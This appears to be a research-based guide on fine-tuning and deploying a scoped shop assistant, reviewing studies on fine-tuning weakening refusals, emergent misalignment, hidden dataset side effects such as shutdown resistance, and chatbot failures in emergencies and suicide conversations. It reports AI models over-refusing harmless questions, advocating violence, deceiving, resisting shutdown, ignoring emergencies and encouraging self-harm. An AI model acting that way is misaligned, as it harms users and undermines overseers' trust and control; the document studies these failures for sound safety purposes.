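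So the activations still distinguished a bank robbery from a harmless request, but the model was less likely to refuse. This fits the earlier finding that SFT mainly changes activations at the end of the prompt. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that produces refusals, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but can be recovered. The probe results are correlational, though, and the probes did less well on requests from other sources, where the separation at the end of the request fell to a median of 84% in the models with weakened refusals. A deployer that uses a probe to detect harmful requests can probably keep it after fine-tuning, but should check it on real messages.

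### Emergent misalignment

Besides making a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, narrow fine-tuning can make it produce harmful content that nobody asked for, which is called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. In replies to questions unrelated to programming, the model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity.

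Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets that cause the effect, including insecure code and wrong financial advice. They then tested for eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If the rate of misconduct rises from r to r′, the score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.5. Ministral 3 14B was the most affected model, with an average score of 0.565. The two newest models were the least affected, averaging 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma still scored 0.425 for deception, and Qwen's low score may have a technical cause, because the LoRA adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

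Training on the same prompts with good answers caused almost no misconduct, so correct plant advice should be safe in this respect. Dangerous advice might not be safe, because bad advice is a known cause of misconduct, and a teacher model could mistakenly recommend mixing two weedkillers that together give off poisonous gas. Nobody has tested how many such answers a gardening dataset could contain before the model's behaviour changed outside gardening.

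Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and each has over 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between misalignment and model size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small properties of the training data, such as the length of the replies, can determine whether a model seems to recover.

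Researchers also disagree about the cause. One explanation is that training strengthens a misaligned persona already in the model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the model simply generalises from its training data. The trained model's replies tended to be more harmful when the test prompt was closer to the training data in the original model's activations, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Recasting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% without changing the content. If they are right, the garden centre should start its tests close to its own data, with questions about pesticides, poisonous plants and pets.

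*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work on three remedies used in production. They made misconduct rarer but left some that appeared only when the prompt contained certain cues, and a few of those cues were completely harmless. Good results on standard questions therefore don't prove that a remedy has worked.

### Side effects that nobody can see in the data

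Insecure code at least looks suspicious to a programmer. By contrast, in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the data's content. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and talking as if it were the 19th century.

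In one of the researchers' methods, a language model turns short descriptions of datasets into about 150 question-and-answer pairs each. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on each dataset and measure the target behaviour. They keep the descriptions that produce the strongest effect while still looking natural and unrelated to that behaviour, make small changes to them and repeat the process. This and three other methods produced 6,575 datasets. One contains everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

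Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and guess which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the participants scored 21% and the language model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

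Most of the datasets (72%) had the same effect on all five other models tested, so the effects aren't specific to one model. However, the researchers searched for such datasets, so the number they found is weak evidence of how often ordinary data has hidden effects. The effects were also often small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But the problem has also occurred by accident. After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that training it on a dataset of business skills had made it less honest.

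Reading the garden centre's synthetic data is still worthwhile, because staff can spot a wrong pruning month or an invented delivery charge. But neither staff nor a language model can rule out side effects by reading the data, and filtering it doesn't rule them out either. In one of the methods, a teacher model with a hidden preference writes the answers, and filters remove every answer that hints at the preference, yet training can still pass it on to the student. A shop that takes all its data from one teacher could have the same problem. The reliable way to check for side effects is to train the model and test what it does.

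### When safety training survives

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), most of the safety gains remained after further training. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, where a language model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't give the amount, and a safe agent asks for it instead of guessing.

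The four open models in the main experiment did poorly on safety at first, so Plaut used DPO to train them to prefer safe attempts, then trained them again to prefer helpful ones. Write S for the safety score after safety training alone, H for the score after helpfulness training alone, and SH for the score after both, in that order. The share of the safety gain that survives is

(SH − H) / (S − H)

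With made-up scores of S = 2.6, H = 1.4 and SH = 2.4, the share of the safety gain that remains after later helpfulness training is (2.4 − 1.4) / (2.6 − 1.4), or 83%. The measured average was 84%. When helpfulness training came first, only 4–11% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training.

These results probably differ from Cao and colleagues' mainly because the studies define safety differently. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the safe reply to a harmful request is a refusal, whereas instruction data mostly shows a model doing as it is told. In ToolEmu, an agent that asks for the missing dose typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, so later helpfulness training is less likely to change this behaviour. Plaut likewise suspects that safe and helpful behaviour overlap in these tasks. Both rounds of training also used the same tasks, while general instructions have little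 in common with the developer's safety training.

The training methods also differ, because DPO limits how far a model moves from its starting point and ordinary SFT does not. Plaut replies that the first round had the same limit and still changed the models far more than the second did. The experiments also don't rule out that the helpfulness training was simply weak. Later training on friendlier replies may therefore leave the garden centre's model still asking before it cancels an order, but no longer refusing to explain how to poison a hedge.

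### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for weaker refusals is to add examples of harmful requests being refused to the training data. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *BackdoorAlign* (2024), tested this in a much harder case, in which an attacker fine-tunes a model on 100 harmful examples. They added 11 safety examples, first unchanged, then with a secret string of 150 random tokens in front. In the second version, the model learns to associate the string with refusing harmful requests, and the provider puts the string before every later conversation. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

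| Model | Original | Harmful training | With 11 safety examples | With 11 examples and secret string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.3 | 94.9 | 34.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 14.9 |

Adding the safety examples had little effect on general ability. GPT-3.5's score on a science test fell from 82.5% to 69.8% after the harmful training alone, and was 70.9% with the plain safety examples and 69.2% with the secret string. These models are old, and the garden centre's data isn't harmful, so a few dozen plain examples might be enough. The garden centre should pair them with similar harmless requests, as it does with its near misses.

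The equivalent for forgetting is to mix in examples of general skills. The evidence for this is weaker, since mixing in old material only partly preserved facts in the work described earlier. Although KuaiRP's training data prompted some tool calls, the model still lost the ability to make several at once. The garden centre should therefore include examples of the exact kinds of messages the model needs to handle, such as those that require two tool calls and those that require none.

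Smaller updates help preserve safety as well as earlier abilities. Cao and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 34–59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54–84% after full fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the ranges were 23–34% and 41–71%. LoRA reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. RefusalGuard limits the update further to protect the parts of the activations involved in refusal, and reports better safety with competitive maths scores. The penalty on the first few tokens, described earlier, also had little effect on performance.

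A deployer can also stop training early. In the runs where insecure code caused emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the last checkpoint before it appeared had on average 93% of the task skill, and 75% in the worst case. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But stopping early failed when they trained on reckless medical advice, because every model became misaligned before it had learned 90% of the task. Stopping early may also do little to preserve ordinary refusals. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weaker refusals, an eighth of the training had already raised compliance with harmful requests by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

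A deployer may be able to repair refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes transferring the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights. This needs no further training, but it requires access to both models' weights.

Whichever remedy it chooses, the garden centre has to test the finished model. It should send the same harmful requests before and after training, along with order messages that need one call, two calls or none, and a varied set of questions on other subjects. In tests after training on insecure code, Domingues and colleagues found no misconduct with the eight questions that many studies of emergent misalignment use, although discrimination had risen by 0.18 on their own scale. For an open model, a probe reading taken just before the reply is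 a quick first check, because it needs no written answers and no judge. It can rank versions of one model by how much their refusals have weakened, but it can't provide a pass mark that works for every model.

The garden centre should repeat these tests after every fine-tune, even if the data hasn't changed. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with three random seeds, compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26.

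## When a refusal or an on-topic answer harms the user

The garden centre's assistant could do well on all of these tests and still harm a customer. Its refusal rate goes up if it refuses to help a parent whose child has eaten foxglove, and its acceptance rate goes up if it tells someone that a poisonous leaf is fine for tea, because the question was about plants. Scoping scores aren't meant to detect either mistake. *OffTopicEval* describes what it measures as safety for the enterprise, as opposed to harm to users.

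### Emergencies in the middle of another task

People may mention an emergency while asking for something else. In *MortalMATH* (2026), Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues combined ten algebra problems with 15 descriptions of the user's situation to make 150 prompts. The situations had five levels of urgency. The lowest level included a noisy airport, the fourth included an overdose and stroke symptoms, and the highest included a cobra bite and a failed parachute. Each description ended with "Anyway, can you help me with this assignment:".

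The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it lacked a final answer in the usual format for maths. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate climbed towards 80% as urgency rose to the top two levels, and it often told the user to call the emergency services. Qwen3 32B and GPT-4.1 nano almost never refused and got over 90% of the problems right even at the highest level. When a user mentioned a smell of burnt toast and a numb face, Qwen's reply began, "Okay, let's solve this polynomial." Claude and Gemini models often gave a warning and then solved the problem anyway. A system prompt that put the user's safety first helped Llama and Gemini but barely changed Qwen.

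Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that training models to reason towards correct answers causes this neglect. But GPT-4.1 nano isn't a reasoning model, so that can't be the whole explanation. The experiment is also small, with three situations and 30 prompts at each level. It scores a reply that opens with "Call 911" and then solves the equation no higher than one that ignores the emergency, so it overstates how many users would get no help.

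The experiment used general models. A scoped assistant, trained on thousands of examples of sticking to its task, might do worse, though the experiment can't show that. The garden centre can test its assistant with messages such as "My son's just eaten some foxglove. Anyway, when will my roses arrive?" The delivery date would be a correct, on-topic answer, but the assistant should send the emergency text and leave the delivery question for later.

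This is easier to get right when an agent's whole job is to hand people over. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) describes an agent at the bank NatWest for customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. It asks questions, classifies the case and sends the customer to the right specialist team. The bank tests it on simulated customers based on historical cases, so every test conversation calls for a handover. A garden centre, by contrast, might get an emergency message twice a year, so a random sample of its old messages would probably contain none.

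### Suicidal remarks

Researchers have mostly studied suicidal messages to general chatbots, companion apps and mental health apps, not to shopping or banking bots. The mental health apps are single-purpose, and a crisis is within their domain. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test in which researchers sent messages showing a rising risk of suicide to 29 chatbots. Scienceline (2026) reports that 24 of the 29 were for mental health care, and that the researchers graded each chatbot as adequate, marginal or inadequate based on whether and how it intervened.

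None of the 29 chatbots was adequate. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that most offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong. A second review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, concludes that good results depend on clinical design rather than on the underlying technology.

General models also miss many cases. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports on a study with simulated teenagers, in which general models failed to refer the user to help in about 25% of conversations and companion chatbots did worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations, including 69 cases where a person expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged this or referred the person elsewhere 56.4% of the time,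 and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time. The logs come from delusional conversations, so these rates may not be typical.

A referral can also come too late or give a number that doesn't work. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a specific phone number. Two of those three gave it two messages after the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, and without a link to place the call. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) warns that a model may send someone to a helpline that has closed or never existed. The garden centre can avoid this by storing the number outside the model and having staff check it regularly.

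Some chatbots offer less help when the user needs more. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), people played fictional clients, included a series of risk factors in what each client said, and rated the chatbot's replies. Sentio, whose researchers took part, reports that the chatbot withdrew as users disclosed more risk. Strict scoping would produce the same pattern by design, because a customer's messages to a florist's chatbot move further off topic as they become more about despair and less about roses.

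*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines how chatbots reply when a user turns down a referral, including whether they admit that they can't call the emergency services or check on the person the next day. A shop's chatbot should admit these limits too, because a customer may assume that someone in the shop is reading the chat.

### Refusals triggered by a word

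Models also refuse people who ask harmless questions in alarming words. RAND researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide and had clinicians rate how likely an answer to each was to help someone act on suicidal thoughts (Euronews, 2025). The chatbots' responses matched the clinicians' ratings for the safest and most dangerous questions but varied widely for those in between. PsyPost reports that Gemini often declined low-risk questions about statistics, and that ChatGPT frequently didn't directly answer low-risk questions such as a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* covers other research in which chatbots showed crisis resources in lower-risk scenarios but missed more obvious high-risk ones, which is consistent with the wording affecting the replies more than the danger did.

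A small calculation shows how a word can cause a refusal. Suppose the garden centre's training set has equal numbers of refused and answered messages. The word "child" appears in 90 refused messages and 10 answered ones, and "foxglove" in 20 refused and 80 answered. A simple classifier that multiplies the odds for each word would judge "Is foxglove safe to grow where my child plays?" as

(90/10) × (20/80) = 9 × ¼ = 2.25

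The odds are 2.25 to 1 in favour of refusing, a probability of 69%, even though this is an ordinary product question. A language model's calculation is far more complicated, but training on unbalanced examples encourages the same shortcut.

As the earlier base-rate calculation showed, most of a shop's refusals may go to customers with proper questions. These mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly among customers. In the *OffTopicEval* tests, Mistral refused proper questions far more often in Hindi than in English. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put short descriptions of the user in front of test questions. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the description was of a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. That model is old, and the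 experiment varied the users' descriptions, not their writing, so it is weak evidence about dialect.

Dialect and indirect phrasing can also hide an emergency. A Scottish parent might report a possible poisoning by saying "The bairn's been at the foxgloves." This contains neither "child" nor "eaten", and an assistant might reply with advice on protecting flowers. People in despair often speak indirectly too. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the open model of the same name, lists missing such cues as a type of failure and gives "don't see how things can get better" as an example of a cue.

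An overall acceptance rate can hide all this. If the assistant wrongly refuses 5% of 9,500 proper questions in English and 30% of 500 in other languages (illustrative figures), the combined refusal rate is only 6.25%. The garden centre would have to calculate the rates separately to notice that one group is refused six times as often.

### Harmful answers inside the domain

Three well-known chatbot failures involved questions that were squarely on topic.

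In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after the journey. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

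New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. In March 2024, The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling them to break the law. It wrongly stated that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. The city kept it running but strengthened the warnings to users. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut it down.

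The New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave had an online meal planner that wrote recipes for whatever ingredients a customer entered. In August 2023, people entered household products, and the planner recommended a mixture of bleach, ammonia and water as a refreshing drink. This mixture gives off toxic gas. The company replied that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately.

Better scope refusals wouldn't have prevented any of these failures. An airline's bot should answer questions about fares, and a city's business bot should answer questions about tips. The meal planner is the closest to an exception, since bleach isn't food, but the request was for a recipe, which was within the tool's scope. It lacked a list of permitted ingredients that ordinary code could check recipes against. For the other two, checking each reply against the official policy would have been a better defence.

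The garden centre faces the same risk. Foxglove leaves look like comfrey leaves, and people have poisoned themselves by making tea from the wrong plant. If a customer describes some hairy leaves and asks whether they are comfrey, a confident "yes" would be on topic but could kill someone. The assistant should decline to identify any plant that a customer wants to eat or drink, even though identifying plants is part of its job.

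An accurate answer can also be wrong for the person asking. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) ran 900 three-turn conversations with three commercial models, in which an increasingly distressed user asked for help choosing a luxury item. In one recurring pattern, the model agreed that the world judges people by status, mildly discouraged the purchase and then gave detailed advice on making it. Whether this harms the user is debatable. The danger is clearer in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which used a language model to play people in crisis talking to real companion chatbots. In one conversation, a simulated widow described preparing to end her life. The chatbot, in character as a friend, called her preparations "loving" and "practical" and gave no crisis resource in 20 turns. It would have passed a test of whether it stayed in role.

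A customer might write to a garden centre's assistant, "I can't see the point of anything since Mum died. Anyway, which of your weedkillers is strongest?" The second sentence asks about a product, so an acceptance test would count a reply that names one as a success. The right reply gives a crisis line, offers a person to talk to and recommends no product.

### Rules on reaching a person

A customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses needs another way to get help, and California and New York City have moved to require one. California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, as *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports, and New York City proposed its own rule three weeks later. The table's California details come from PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), and its New York details come from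 Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026) and Brinsa's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026).

| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force from 1 January 2027 | Public hearing set for 19 November 2026 |
| Applies to | Businesses with more than $500 million in revenue | Any company doing business in the city |
| Access to a person | A good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or a callback | One step, such as "Press 0", to join a queue, or an alternative if nobody is free |
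| Fines | Up to $5,000 per violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500, plus restitution |

Both also require companies to tell customers they are dealing with a machine. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, California's definition of a customer service agent covers only natural persons, so a company can't comply by passing the customer to a second bot.

Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*, summarises the city's proposal as a duty to connect people quickly to a human if the chatbot can't help. Brinsa describes a less strict draft, in which a company that offers no route to a person is presumed to be breaking the rule but can argue otherwise, and can offer a contact form or a callback instead when staff are busy. The draft also treats it as deceptive to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give irrelevant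 or unresponsive answers. A shop whose assistant answers every complaint about a double charge with "I can only help with plants and orders" might break that rule.

The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* objected to the five-minute limit in an earlier version of AB 1609. It argued that the limit would be hard to enforce because companies didn't have to record response times, and that the law should focus on whether customers get their problems solved. New York's draft would partly do this by requiring companies to count, at least once a year, the conversations resolved without a person and those with customers who had already been through the system in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa points out that many companies instead count every chat that never reaches an employee as a success, even if the customer gave up. He also cites a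 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes.

Neither measure is designed for emergencies. The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who wrote AB 1609, argues that delays in reaching a person can affect access to medication and health care, but the bill requires human service only during normal business hours. Fifteen minutes is far too long to wait when a child has been poisoned. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but it exempts bots used only for customer service. A garden centre would therefore have to provide for emergencies on its own initiative.

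### Strict refusal or brief help

The case for strict refusal is strongest in regulated industries. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant in clinical research software that should answer questions about settings and documents. If someone asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional norms. A fixed refusal also takes little work to build, and it is easy to test because every off-topic message has the same correct reply. The company also doesn't have to defend medical advice that its staff aren't qualified to give.

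*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that refusing to engage with people in crisis in order to avoid liability is a missed opportunity to help them, and that chatbots should follow the model of community helpers. Seven of its authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells chatbots, and two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention, so they have an interest in the answer. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* offers some independent support. It cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content, and suggests that chatbots may have become too cautious.

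The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The framework for regulated software allows redirecting a user as well as refusing, and Delcourt and colleagues, who favour blocking everything by default, want developers to identify edge cases and handle them explicitly. The garden centre has about three options for handling the foxglove message.

| Policy | Reply to "My child has just eaten foxglove. What do I do?" |
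|---|---|
| Strict refusal | I'm sorry, I can only help with plants, products, orders and opening hours. |
| Refusal with a referral | I can't give medical advice. Please speak to a doctor. |
| Brief help with redirection | Call the emergency services or a poison centre now, even if your child seems well. I can't call them for you. Keep a piece of the plant to show them. |

The first reply doesn't help the parent. The second is accurate but doesn't convey urgency, and a parent whose child seems well might wait for an appointment. The third takes a few seconds to read and doesn't attempt a diagnosis. Because its text is fixed, it is nearly as easy to implement as the refusal and just as predictable. It is uncertain whether a refusal would protect the shop in court, since the Air Canada ruling was about a false statement, not a failure to help.

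Recognising when to send the text is harder. Suppose 10,000 messages include two emergencies, and a detector catches both but also flags 1% of the rest, which makes about 100 false alarms. If the software replaced the assistant's reply each time, about 100 customers with ordinary questions about plants such as lavender would get emergency advice instead of an answer. When the detector is unsure, the software could keep the normal answer and put one line above it: "If someone has swallowed part of a plant, call the emergency services or a poison centre now." A false alarm would then only give the customer an extra line to read, so the garden centre could make the detector much more sensitive.
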